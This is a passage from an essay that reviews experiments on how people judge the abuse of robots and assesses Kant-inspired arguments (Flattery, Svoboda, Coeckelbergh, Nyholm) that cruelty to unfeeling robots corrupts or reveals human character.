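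Facts unrelated to suffering also affected how much people blamed the attacker. In the third study, 532 people blamed the attacker less if the victim was called a "sex robot" than if it was called a "social robot". In the fourth, 393 people judged assaults less harshly when the attacker had paid for sex, and payment made more difference when the victim was a robot than when the victim was a human sex worker. Buying access to a robot doesn't make it less able to feel, so people were probably also thinking about what robots are for and what their owners may do with them.

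### Kindness can also make a mind

If people perceive a mind in the victim whenever someone does wrong, they should also perceive one in the recipient when someone does good. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. Depending on the version of the story, they imagined repairing the robot, only moving it to the next room, or watching the relative do one of these things.

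People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it. They also attributed more moral rights to it and were more reluctant to throw it away, but they were no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. The belief that it could feel pleasure statistically accounted for the differences in moral rights and in reluctance to throw it away. These differences did not appear when people imagined a relative repairing the robot.

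This may help explain the refusals at the Pleo workshop. Caring for something may encourage the belief that it can feel, and that belief may then make it harder to discard. But people may also just dislike throwing away something they have worked on. The sample was small, and the researchers and their assistants recruited participants from among their acquaintances.

If re-oiling George had made readers in Wieringa and colleagues' experiments think he could feel, the comparison would have hidden some of the effect of harm. This probably didn't happen, because in Tanibe and colleagues' study, watching someone else repair a robot didn't change how much of a mind it seemed to have.

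### Children and adults

Children are much more willing than adults to say that a robot can be hurt. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushed a victim named Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the version. The researchers asked 156 American adults the same questions online. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

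| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: how much Drew was hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: how much Drew was hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Children: Drew's capacity for feelings | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Adults: Drew's capacity for feelings | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The adults thought the robot had almost no feelings and was hurt no more than the bear. The children thought that the robot was hurt nearly as much as the boy and that whoever hurt it deserved about the same punishment as someone who hurt a boy.

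In a third experiment, with 148 children aged 5 to 10, older children attributed fewer feelings to the robot and were more likely to think that mistreating it was okay. Children's views of the victim's feelings predicted this judgment better than their views of its ability to think and control itself. Believing that the robot can suffer therefore plausibly explains much of young children's concern.

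Some of the children may have been pretending, however. They also attributed a fair amount of feeling to the bear, and in a fourth experiment some of them gave tokens to a rock when they could have exchanged them for a prize. Reinecke and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but think younger children may really believe that robots have minds. They also acknowledge that a child who says it is "not okay" to push a robot may be thinking of the robot's owner.

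The adults rated the robot as hurt 1.51 points less than the boy, but wanted only 0.37 points less punishment for the person who mistreated it. They wanted 0.93 points less for mistreating the bear, even though they didn't think the bear was hurt any less than the robot. Something other than suffering must have made the robot's case seem more serious than the bear's. The reason could be the robot's price, since being pushed over might damage it, or what people think of someone who bullies a machine that talks and walks.

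### How much of the concern this belief explains

Belief in suffering explains only a small part of the disapproval of most adults in these experiments. They condemned Dr Richardson about as much when George had no emotional abilities, and wanted nearly as much punishment for mistreating a robot as for mistreating a boy. Küster and colleagues found that people who watched real robots were just as sceptical, rating the pain of both Spot and Atlas close to the bottom of the scale. Belief in suffering better explains which robots people think it is worse to harm, and it may explain most of a five-year-old's concern.

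But an average rating near 2 could come from a group in which nearly everyone is sceptical and a few people are convinced. The ratings for the harmed, emotional George in the second experiment were spread widely enough that some readers must have been above the midpoint, and those readers might have objected only because they thought George could suffer. People who give low ratings may also be unsure. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a robot feels pain may disagree that it can, and still think that stabbing it for fun is reckless.

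None of these samples is nationally representative, so they can't show what share of the public thinks that present robots or AI systems are sentient. The answers may also be out of date. Wieringa and colleagues registered their experiments in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. Reinecke and colleagues mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and that Google was denying it its rights. Lemoine was responding only to text, without a body or a whimper to sway him. People who come to share his view of chatbots may also more readily believe that a robot that can converse as well can be hurt.

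## The reasons people give for condemning robot mistreatment

Most adults who condemn mistreating a robot do not think the robot suffers, so something else must explain most of their disapproval. When researchers ask for reasons, many people talk about what sort of person would do such a thing, mainly when the robot looks lifelike. It is hard to tell whether this is why they object or a reason they found afterwards.

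### Three robots, three videos

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 201 people online and showed each person one of three videos, chosen at random. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* reanalyses the same people's answers, so the two papers are a single set of evidence.

Each of the three videos lasted about 35 seconds. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged, spider-like robot one at a time. In another, people laughed at a two-legged robot while they kicked and pushed it over. In the third, people hit, shoved, taunted and laughed at a Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

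The researchers wanted to know whether the "uncanny valley", the idea that almost-human robots repel people, would make viewers less protective. It didn't. Viewers found the two-legged robot the eeriest, but its treatment made them at least as angry as the humanoid's did. These were the average ratings:

| | Spider-like | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
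| Viewer's anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Viewer's guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |

Viewers of either lifelike robot were clearly angrier than viewers of the spider. Yang and colleagues also describe guilt as significantly higher for both lifelike robots, but their 95% confidence interval for the difference between the humanoid and the spider includes zero (−0.13 to 1.04), so there may be no difference in guilt between those two.

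Software also used viewers' webcams to count their brief expressions of anger. The average was 0.42 per person for the two-legged robot, 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. With averages this low, most viewers of each video must have shown none.

Yang and colleagues interpret anger as a sign that people thought the robot was treated unjustly. But the questionnaire only measured how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated viewers felt, and laughing bullies can annoy a viewer who doesn't think the robot was wronged.

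### From property to character

The researchers then asked viewers open questions about what had gone through their minds, whether the treatment was morally acceptable, and how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal. They also asked whether society should protect robots by law and who should be responsible for treating them ethically.

People who watched the robot spider lose its legs mostly wrote about machines and property. One wrote that it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal", and another compared the act to smashing a phone in anger. Those who objected often called the act a waste. Some apologised for feeling bad, like the viewer who "did irrationally feel bad for it". Another thought the treatment was acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain".

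With the two lifelike robots, people wrote much more about the abusers. Many still said that the robot had no feelings, but they no longer thought this settled the matter. The table sorts some of their answers, and some about the spider, by explanation for public concern.

| Explanation | What viewers wrote | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting claim | "we should not train people to depersonalize" | Spider-like |
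| Corrupting claim | "eventually you may treat an animal or another person poorly" | Lifelike |
| Revealing claim | Such a person "likely also would want to treat people poorly" | Two-legged |
| Revealing claim | "It really shows their moral character" | Lifelike |
| Concern for the robot | "I felt bad for the poor little dude" | Lifelike |
| Concern for the robot | Robots should have "the right to exist" | Humanoid |
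| Loss of something useful | "wasteful and disrespectful to destroy property" | Spider-like |

Many answers are harder to classify. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" could mean that bullying a machine leads to bullying children, or that the same sort of person does both. Someone who only thinks the abuser is dangerous doesn't need to decide which. Another viewer wrote that emulating a bully is "disrespectful to your own character/soul". This viewer objects to the act itself, as a wrong the abuser does to himself, regardless of what he does next.

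People also combined reasons. One person said in a single sentence that they felt "awful for the robot" and ashamed of the human race. Someone who objects on grounds of character may therefore also pity the robot.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, so their quotations show that ordinary people make both claims about character, but not which claim is more common. The shift from reasons about property to reasons about character is also a matter of degree, since the viewer who worried about training people to depersonalise had watched the spider.

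### Moral outlook and views on the law

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* also compares people with different moral outlooks. Viewers completed a standard questionnaire on how much weight they give to five moral concerns. The researchers averaged each person's scores for harm and fairness, subtracted the average for loyalty, authority and purity, and called the result "progressivism". They then split the sample at the median score, with 100 people in the upper half and 101 in the lower.

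The median progressivism score was 1.63, so a person could fall in the "low progressivism" half and still give more weight to harm and fairness than to tradition and order. The comparison is therefore between more progressive people and less progressive people, who were not necessarily conservative.

Outlook made little difference to the ratings. People in the upper half were more willing to be near the robot, but the researchers report no such difference in anger. They also found no significant difference in how the robot's appearance affected the two halves.

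*Whether We Care, How We Reason* reports that the written answers differed more. Less progressive viewers of the lifelike robots said that the abuse reflected badly on the people doing it. More progressive viewers condemned it more strongly and were more likely to talk about the future. The researchers conclude that a robot's appearance determines whether people care about it, while people's moral outlook shapes how they reason. The claim about outlook is shaky because the researchers had already grouped the answers by outlook when they looked for themes, and the quotations from more progressive viewers also include many remarks about character.

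Most viewers of the spider, in both halves, thought that property law gave enough legal protection. Among the 68 less progressive viewers of the lifelike robots, roughly 40% supported some legal protection and 60% opposed it. (The researchers give no such figures for the other groups.) One supporter wanted robots to have the same rights against mistreatment as animals. An opponent said that nobody protects a toaster, and that a toaster made to look human is "still a toaster".

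Viewers who were more progressive often made protection conditional. "If they become sentient then yes, there should be laws," one wrote. People who reason this way would base legal protection on feelings they evidently think robots don't have yet. If they also condemn the abuse now, as many in that group did, they must have another reason.

### Why character comes up when the robot looks lifelike

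These answers are puzzling because the robot's shape should be irrelevant if what matters is the abuser's character and the robot feels nothing. A person who slowly pulls the legs off a mechanical spider might seem at least as cruel as one who pushes over a humanoid.

Perhaps the lifelike body triggers sympathy and people look for a reason afterwards. Someone who has just said that a robot has no feelings can hardly say that hurting it was wrong, but can respectably criticize the abuser's character instead. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often make moral arguments this way, to justify what they already feel. People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, no shopper mentioned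 its position.

But a robot's appearance may also be a good reason to think worse of its abuser. Most people feel some reluctance to kick a robot that staggers like a child, so anyone who does it for fun either lacks that reluctance or enjoys overriding it, which need not be true of someone who breaks a gadget. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a man in a rage who beats a very doglike robot as it cowers and cries. Sparrow thinks it hard to deny that the man does something reprehensible, even if he bought the robot for this purpose. On this view, people who mention character only for lifelike robots are consistent.

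Viewers may have written about bullies because they had just watched people behave like bullies, whatever the robot looked like. The people who abused the two lifelike robots were laughing, and one group also taunted its robot. The person with the spider robot worked through its legs one by one, and several viewers took this for an experiment. One thought it was "probably a test to see how it would react", and another called it excellent training for a robot that has to function despite damage. With only one video for each robot, nobody can separate the effect of its shape from the effect of what people did to it.

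I think the laughter probably explains a good part of the shift, but it can't easily explain all of it, because some viewers gave the robot's lifelikeness as their reason. One viewer of the two-legged robot thought abusing it was wrong "since it seems so life-like". In Wieringa's experiments, however, readers thought about equally badly of the man who stabbed a robot whether or not the robot had emotional abilities, though those stories varied the robot's abilities and not its appearance.

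### The same abuse of a robot and a human

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, kept the abuser's behaviour constant across human and robot victims by using a 2019 video from the studio Corridor Digital. In the video, engineers torment what looks like Boston Dynamics' Atlas until it turns on them. The studio had filmed an actor and then drawn a computer-generated Atlas over him, so the same kicks existed in footage with a human victim.

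The researchers showed 14 clips of the abuse, ranging from insults to a gunshot, with either the actor or the robot as the victim. People rated each clip on a seven-point scale where 1 meant "forbidden", 2 "unacceptable", 3 "frowned upon" and 4 "discretionary". The average rating was 2.40 for the human and 2.53 for the robot, not a significant difference (p = 0.275). Their figures imply that any real difference is unlikely to exceed about a third of a point.

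This surprising result may come partly from the method. Bartneck and Keijsers removed 39 of their 166 participants, mostly because they thought the footage was unrealistic. The people removed were less inclined to anthropomorphise than the rest. With everyone included, abuse of the robot was a little more acceptable (2.61 versus 2.41, p = 0.076). Of the 34 people who found the footage unrealistic, 23 had watched the human, so some of the remaining participants who watched him may also have suspected a stunt and judged his abusers leniently.

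The scale also measures whether people think an act is allowed, not how wrong they think it is. Smashing an office printer, for example, is also unacceptable. Researchers who asked about wrongness found a clear difference between human and robot victims. Küster and Swiderska's participants rated pointing a taser at a human as much worse than pointing it at a robot. In *Hitting a robot vs. hitting a human*, people judged most of ten kinds of transgression less immoral when the victim was a robot.

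Bartneck and Keijsers offer two explanations for their result. People may have regarded the robot as humanlike, or they may have thought abusive behaviour is wrong in itself because of what it expresses about the abuser. They prefer the first because of how people rated two further clips in which the victim fights back. People judged the human's retaliation more acceptable than the robot's (3.74 versus 2.99), although the movements were the same. The researchers reason that if abusive behaviour were wrong whoever the victim is, these ratings should have matched as well.

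That argument doesn't work because anyone who saw the robot as humanlike should also have excused it for fighting back, so the difference counts equally against both explanations. The robot is also the attacker in those clips. A viewer can think that kicking a machine reveals a bully's bad character and still be alarmed by a machine that hits people.

Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people give robots something like the status of animals, with protection from harm but no right to defend themselves. They cite an experiment in which children met a humanoid robot named Robovie, which then had to go into a closet despite its protests. A small majority of the 15-year-olds disapproved of this treatment, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling Robovie.

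### Testing, malice and fun

Evidence on how the abuser's motive affects condemnation would help most here, but there is very little. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of showing everyone the same kick, then telling some that it is a balance test and others that the kicker finds it funny.

Küster and Swiderska showed people pictures of a hand holding a taser or a flower. The taser lowered approval by 2.78 points when it threatened a human but by only 0.72, about a quarter as much, when it threatened a robot. If people judged a gesture only by the intention behind it, the two figures should be similar. Someone who thinks people condemn robot mistreatment because it reveals bad character could answer that wanting to hurt a person reveals a worse character than wanting to hurt a machine. The pictures also varied the act along with the motive, since pointing a taser and offering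 a flower are different acts, so the drop in approval can't be attributed to motive alone.

A better experiment would vary both the motive and the robot's appearance. If people care about character, kicking a robot for fun should seem much worse than kicking it in a test, even when the robot is a plain box. If they are rationalising sympathy, kicking a lifelike robot should seem wrong whatever the motive, and kicking a box should seem acceptable even when it is done for fun.

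A more unusual case would better show whether people are concerned for the robot or for human character. Suppose a man smashes a featureless box because he wrongly believes that it can feel pain. He shows considerable cruelty, but there is nothing to pity. People who really object on grounds of character should condemn him strongly.

### How the question shapes the answer

People write about the robot when researchers ask them about it. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, showed 442 Americans, roughly representative of the population by age, sex, race and politics, a video of a robot called Ray introducing itself. Ray was a humanoid, a six-legged machine or a one-eyed column, depending on the version. The participants then wrote short stories about a human treating Ray in a particular way, such as caring for it, harming it, being fair to it, betraying it or oppressing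 it.

Violence was the most common theme in the stories about harm (131 mentions), followed by verbal attacks (54) and treating Ray as an object (51). In the stories about unfairness, people mostly kept Ray apart from others (108 mentions). In one, a restaurant hostess told to expect four people asks whether the party means three. In another, a man unplugs Ray to charge his phone. In the stories about care, people chatted politely with Ray, acknowledged that it was someone, or protected it from damage.

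Banks concludes that people imagine good treatment as bringing a robot closer to human status and bad treatment as returning it to the status of an object. Few of these wrongs require the robot to feel pain, and neither did overriding Nao's will. So "concern for the robot" may include concern about insult, exclusion and broken promises, as well as suffering.

These stories don't show that their writers believe robots can suffer such wrongs. The harm prompt mentioned Ray's "physical, mental or emotional well-being", which implies that Ray has some, and Banks excluded answers that rejected the premise. People can also write about a snubbed object without believing it has feelings. Banks didn't compare the three robots, so the stories can't show whether appearance mattered.

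Yang and colleagues' questions influenced the answers in other ways. Asking whether treatment is "morally acceptable" invites remarks about character because it asks viewers to judge the person responsible. The question about animals came before the one about laws, so it may have prompted the viewer who wanted robots to have animals' rights. But some viewers made comparisons unprompted. One who was only describing an immediate reaction felt bad for the robot "like it was a mis-treated pet".

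Researchers could test whether people's judgments depend on the reasons they give. If people say that abusing a robot is wrong because it makes the abuser crueller, researchers could tell them that, as far as anyone knows, it has no such effect, and then ask again whether the abuse was wrong. People who still say it was were probably not relying on that reason.

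## Kant's argument about cruelty to animals, applied to robots

Some viewers who condemned robot abuse worried that people who bully machines may go on to bully people. The philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) made a similar argument about animals. He thought people owe nothing to animals themselves but should still not be cruel to them, partly because cruelty hardens people against each other. Philosophers have applied his argument to robots because it seems to explain how kicking a machine could be wrong even if it feels nothing. But the argument depends on claims about human psychology that are harder to defend for robots than for animals.

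### The faithful old dog

Kant's best-known remarks on animals come from *Lectures on Ethics*, a book of students' notes from his lectures, probably taken in the 1770s. He says that animals are not self-conscious and exist only as a means to human ends, so people have no direct duties to them. But he adds that animal behaviour is often analogous to human behaviour, and that people who respond well to it are practising their duties to one another.

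Kant gives the example of a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. By analogy with a human servant, the dog deserves a reward, and its master ought to keep it until it dies. If he shoots it because it can no longer work, he breaks no duty to the dog, since it "cannot judge". But he damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show other people, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

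In the next sentence Kant adds that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. So he makes the corrupting claim and then the revealing claim without separating them. He illustrates them with William Hogarth's engravings *The Stages of Cruelty* (1751), which, as he describes them, show a child pinching a dog's or cat's tail, then a grown man running over a child with his cart, and finally a murder. The engravings fit either claim, because the boy may have become crueller with practice or been cruel from the start.

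Kant thought that scientists who experiment on living animals act cruelly but have a praiseworthy aim that can justify it, whereas nothing justifies cruelty for sport. A follower of Kant could similarly excuse the engineers who kicked Spot but not Kai Cenat and his friends, who kicked a robot for fun. However, Kant also said that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because the sight of death has hardened them. If doctors become hardened despite their good motives, an engineer who kicks lifelike robots every day may become hardened too.

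### A duty to oneself

Kant returned to the subject in section 17 of the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), this section is the only text on animal ethics that he authorised. It should therefore count for more than the students' notes.

Svoboda's *Duties Regarding Nature* quotes the central passage, in which Kant writes that cruelty to animals is opposed to a person's duty to himself because it "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering". This gradually destroys a natural tendency that is very useful to morality in dealing with other people. Kant allows people to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to make them work within their capacities. He thinks people should be grateful to an old horse or dog, as if it were a member of the household, but says the duty to be grateful is one they owe to themselves.

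For Kant, people cannot owe a duty to a horse, because having a duty to someone means being constrained by that person's will, and he thought only human beings could constrain one another in this way. He held that anyone who feels a duty *to* an animal has confused it with a duty *regarding* the animal, a mistake he calls an "amphiboly". He would presumably say the same about duties to today's robots.

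### Two readings of the argument

Most commentators think Kant objected to cruelty only because it leads to harm to people. Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out this causal reading in roughly these steps:

1. People who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat other people badly. (Factual)
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat others badly. (Moral)
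3. So people ought to avoid treating animals badly.

On the other reading, cruelty violates a duty to oneself even if no person is ever harmed as a result. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, develops an argument of this kind:

1. People have a duty to themselves to develop good dispositions, such as benevolence, so they must not erode them. (Moral)
2. Anyone who knowingly causes an animal unnecessary harm erodes a good disposition or develops a bad one. (Factual)
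3. So people have a duty to themselves not to cause animals unnecessary harm.

By "unnecessary" Svoboda means that the purpose is trivial or that some reasonable, less harmful means would achieve it.

A case from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) shows how the two readings differ. In it, a man who knows he is the last person on earth tortures a dog. On the causal reading he has done nothing wrong, because he can't go on to harm other people, but on the duty-to-oneself reading he has done wrong by making himself a worse person.

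Svoboda thinks the causal reading is too weak to be what Kant meant. Kant greatly admired a man who is cold and indifferent to the suffering of others but helps them out of duty. Someone could therefore lose all sympathy by being cruel to animals and still do everything he owes to people. Svoboda argues that on the causal reading, beating a dog to death with a shovel would be inadvisable but not wrong. But Kant says people have a duty to refrain from cruelty.

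This criticism is slightly overstated. Drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home without hitting anyone, and cruelty could be wrong for the same reason if it made people much more dangerous. But the causal reading still makes the wrongness of cruelty depend on how much more dangerous it makes people. If cruelty to dogs had this effect only on people who were already violent, then on this reading a gentle person could beat a dog without doing anything wrong.

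The duty-to-oneself reading also depends on a psychological claim, that cruelty changes the person's feelings or character, even if that change never affects anyone else. Both readings therefore need a form of the corrupting claim, but only the causal reading also needs spillover, a change in how the person treats others. In one remark from the lectures, quoted by Svoboda, Kant calls tormenting animals "demeaning to ourselves", which may require neither corruption nor spillover.

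### Flattery's robot version

Flattery adapts the causal reading by replacing animals with "sentient-like" robots, meaning robots that look and behave like beings that can feel:

1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat other people badly. (Factual)
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat others badly. (Moral)
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

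A robot dog is sentient-like, unlike a robot arm in a car factory. Treating a robot "badly" means doing something to it that would be wrong if it were a moral patient. Flattery assumes the moral premise and admits that he knows of no study showing that people who mistreat robots come to treat others worse.

His defence of the factual premise relies on four more specific claims, all of them factual:

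- Sentient-like robots trigger people's moral reactions, such as distress at seeing something hurt.
- These reactions depend more on how the robot behaves than on whether people believe it can feel.
- People who regularly suppress these reactions weaken them.
- People with weaker reactions treat others worse, because nobody has time to think through every encounter and good habits have to do much of the work.

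There is good support for the claim that robots trigger moral reactions even in people who say that robots feel nothing. Flattery writes that every participant in Darling's workshop refused to destroy a Pleo, but one man eventually took a hatchet to his group's robot. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that people's beliefs about robots do matter somewhat.

The claim that suppressing these reactions weakens them has much weaker support. The experiments mostly measured a reaction once, and none followed people who overrode it for months. Wieringa's participants became less willing to shake a robot that seemed to be in pain once they had already done so. This is the opposite of hardening, although a laboratory experiment may be too short for a habit to form.

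A version of the argument based on duties to oneself would need the claims about triggering and suppressing reactions to robots, but not the claim that people with weaker reactions treat others worse. It would also need Svoboda's premise that people have a duty to themselves not to erode their good dispositions. This version is easier to defend empirically, but only to people who accept that they have duties to themselves.

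### What changes when the victim feels nothing

Kant thought that cruelty to animals dulls people's shared feeling of their suffering. A robot that feels nothing has no suffering to share, so someone who kicks it ignores only the appearance of suffering. Kant's argument still applies to robots if sympathy responds to appearances and ignoring them makes people less sympathetic in general. But people may instead learn to tell appearance from reality. Actors who pretend to stab someone on stage every night, for example, presumably don't become indifferent to real stabbings.

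Svoboda's factual premise also doesn't apply directly to robots, because it concerns harm to living organisms. Extending it to robots would require claiming that people erode their good dispositions by knowingly causing the *appearance* of unnecessary harm. This is a much bolder claim, and it would also cover violent acting and perhaps violent video games.

Kant did object to some ways of treating things that feel nothing. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he condemns wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, such as crystals and plants, because it weakens people's tendency to love something without wanting to use it. In the lectures he says that people should not destroy things that somebody could still use. His examples of lifeless things are natural, not manufactured, but hitchBOT seems to fit both concerns. Its followers loved it without having any use for it, and the vandals ruined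 something other people valued.

The duty not to destroy useful things also resembles what people said about plainer machines. Viewers of the spider-like robot complained of waste, as did some participants asked to hit Pepper. Kant says people need to consider only their neighbour, not the thing itself. This duty would explain why it is wrong to smash a useful robot, but not why it should be worse to smash one that cries.

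Robots that have served for a long time are a closer parallel to Kant's old dog. Flattery mentions soldiers who became attached to their robots and wanted damaged ones repaired rather than replaced. Kant might say that these soldiers are right to be loyal, because people need loyalty in dealing with one another. But the analogy with a faithful servant is weaker for a robot, because the dog learned to serve its master, while the robot did only what its makers built it to do.

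The case against mistreating robots also depends more on Kant's factual claims. If those claims are false, most people would still think it wrong to torture a dog, because the dog suffers. But if mistreating an unfeeling robot has no effect on the person who does it, both readings allow its owner to torture it.

### Whether it matters that robots don't suffer

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), the computer ethicists Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object to comparing robots with animals. They argue, as Flattery quotes them, that the comparison overlooks the "fundamental difference" that animals suffer and robots do not.

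Flattery replies that Kant's argument for protecting animals depends on the likeness people perceive between animals and themselves, not on animals' suffering. Kant accepted that animals can feel but thought they had no moral status, because they are not rational. People can perceive the same likeness in a robot, so the argument can apply to robots even if they cannot suffer.

A related objection remains, which is that people become hardened only when they believe they are hurting something. Someone who is certain that Pleo feels nothing may get used to smashing toys without getting used to ignoring pain. He may not be practising cruelty, since being cruel usually means being willing to make something suffer. Paula Sweeney raises the point about belief in her criticism of the argument.

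Flattery answers that such beliefs don't affect people's moral reactions very much, as the response to Spot shows. That explains why a person might wince before kicking a robot, but it doesn't show that kicking it anyway changes how the person responds to people. A surgeon also has to override a reluctance to cut into a body, but probably learns to cut when it helps the patient.

This reply has the odd consequence that someone who feels nothing for a robot would not be corrupted by mistreating it, because he has no reaction to suppress. A man who sees Pleo as no different from a toaster could smash it without risk to his character, whereas someone who pitied it and smashed it anyway would be in danger. The argument is therefore strongest for people who already feel for robots. Objecting to the man who feels nothing would require saying that his indifference is itself a flaw, which is closer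 to the revealing claim.

### Why a harmless act should make anyone crueller

Nozick questioned Kant's view of animals more generally. He asked why, if it is all right to do anything to an animal, doing it should make a person more likely to hurt people. Someone who enjoys hitting a baseball with a bat doesn't become more likely to hit people's heads, because he understands the difference. Nozick also asked whether butchers, whom Kant had mentioned as an example of hardened people, commit more murders. But he accepted that only evidence could show whether the way people treat animals affects the way they treat each other.

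Kant would answer that animals resemble people in ways that baseballs do not. A dog yelps when someone hits it, so the person hitting it has to ignore much the same signs of distress that a child would show. The same reasoning applies to a robot that whimpers, but not to a box. This fits the finding that people care more about lifelike robots than about mechanical-looking ones.

But if the resemblance is misleading, perhaps people should learn to disregard it. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* makes this criticism of Kant, arguing that he relies on an analogy between humans and animals that he himself considers mistaken. On this view, he would be more consistent if he advised people not to make the mistake. The criticism is even stronger for robots, because dogs feel pain when they yelp and most people think robots don't.

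Flattery's account of moral reactions suggests a reply to Nozick's puzzle. If these reactions are automatic, people can't stop them by reminding themselves how a robot works. Darling knew exactly how her Pleo worked and still comforted it. But people can sometimes learn to ignore a false alarm without ignoring real ones. Someone may get used to a faulty smoke detector at work and still leave the house when the one at home goes off. If people can learn to ignore their reactions to robots in the same way, the puzzle remains.

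### The wrong reason, even for animals

*Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* (Camenzind, 2021) recounts that critics since Arthur Schopenhauer in the nineteenth century have complained that Kant misunderstands what is wrong with cruelty to animals. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) argues that if animals matter only because people care about them, then tearing off a kitten's head is no worse than tearing off a teddy bear's, apart from the risk that it makes someone more violent. Surely the main thing wrong with tearing off a kitten's head is what happens to the kitten.

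The same complaint applies to the duty-to-oneself reading, because a man who spares a kitten only to improve his own character also seems to misunderstand why he should spare it.

The comparison with a teddy bear does not weaken Kant's argument when it is applied to robots. If a robot feels nothing, the argument overlooks no suffering, and a reason about human beings may be the right kind of reason not to mistreat it. Some philosophers of robotics still object. David Gunkel complains that Darling's use of the argument treats robots only as instruments for human benefit. Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots are not moral patients, so it treats nobody as an instrument. His reply works only if that assumption is true. If robots could suffer, Kant's argument would be as inadequate for them as it is for animals.

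Some Kantians have tried to fix the problem for animals. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that people have direct duties to animals because things can be good or bad for an animal from its own point of view. Nothing is good or bad for an unfeeling robot in this sense. Anyone who accepts her argument therefore has to agree with Johnson and Verdicchio that animals and robots are fundamentally different, at least with regard to direct duties.

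### Coeckelbergh's four arguments

Mark Coeckelbergh uses Kant's dog as the starting point for a broader view. He sets aside whether robots have minds and argues that people should give a robot indirect moral standing if any one of these conditions is met:

- Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as likely to do bad things to people.
- Someone has become attached to the robot and has feelings for it.
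- The robot takes part in a worthwhile activity with people, such as play or work, that should continue.
- Someone seriously doubts whether the robot lacks moral standing of its own.

If mistreating robots doesn't make people treat others worse, the argument about bad character no longer shows a danger to people. The mistreatment may still show bad character, because an act can do that without having later effects. But for Coeckelbergh, whether it does depends partly on how other people see the act, and they may be wrong. On his view, the reaction of people who called Noel Sharkey a monster for banging a robot seal's head on a table would count in the seal's favour, even if Sharkey did it only to make a point about machines.

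The arguments from attachment and shared activity don't depend on the causal premise. Coeckelbergh's examples include a care robot that comforts a patient and, for comparison, a blind person's dog. Harming either would hurt the person who relies on it. This is a good reason to leave someone else's robot alone, and it covers Frauke Zeller's worry about the children who loved hitchBOT, but it doesn't protect a robot that nobody loves or needs.

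The argument from doubt also still holds. Coeckelbergh recommends caution because people have made terrible mistakes about the moral standing of animals and other human beings. He calls this an indirect argument because it begins with a person's doubt, not with facts about the robot. But the doubt is serious because the person might wrong the robot itself. Someone who spares a robot for this reason is mostly concerned about its possible welfare, not about human character.

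### Nyholm's argument from respect for humanity

Sven Nyholm offers a different Kantian argument in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020). *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots; Ethics, Agency and Anthropomorphism* (Farina, 2022), a review of the book, explains that he sees no direct duties to robots until they develop something like a human or animal inner life. But he thinks people should treat robots that look or behave like humans or animals with some restraint, out of respect for the humans and other moral patients they resemble. Farina compares him with Anne Gerdes, who had argued that cruelty to robots may corrupt the person who commits it. Nyholm extends this harm to "the humanity in all of us".

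Kant's Formula of Humanity, which Korsgaard quotes in *Fellow Creatures*, tells people always to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. A robot has no humanity to respect, but it can imitate or represent humanity. Nyholm and colleagues (2023) note in *Social Robots and Society* that some views of robots' moral standing depend on this ability. On such a view, beating a humanoid robot might disrespect people in the way that spitting on someone's portrait disrespects that person.

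If mistreating a robot is wrong because it shows disrespect for people, it is wrong even if it doesn't make anyone crueler to humans. Similarly, spitting on a portrait is an insult whether or not the person who does it later attacks anyone. The claim that mistreating robots corrupts character would still need evidence.

Mistreating a humanlike robot may not always express disrespect for humanity. Engineers smash crash-test dummies, which are roughly human in shape, to save human lives, and few people find this insulting to humanity. Motive and setting seem to matter as well as shape. Taunting a humanoid robot for fun may express contempt for people, whereas pushing one, such as Atlas, to test its balance probably doesn't. Robert Sparrow's argument about vice similarly depends on what an act expresses about the person who does it.

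### How well ordinary reactions fit

Broadie and Pybus point out in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* that Kant thought his moral philosophy expressed the views of ordinary people. He would therefore have wanted his theory to match what most people think.

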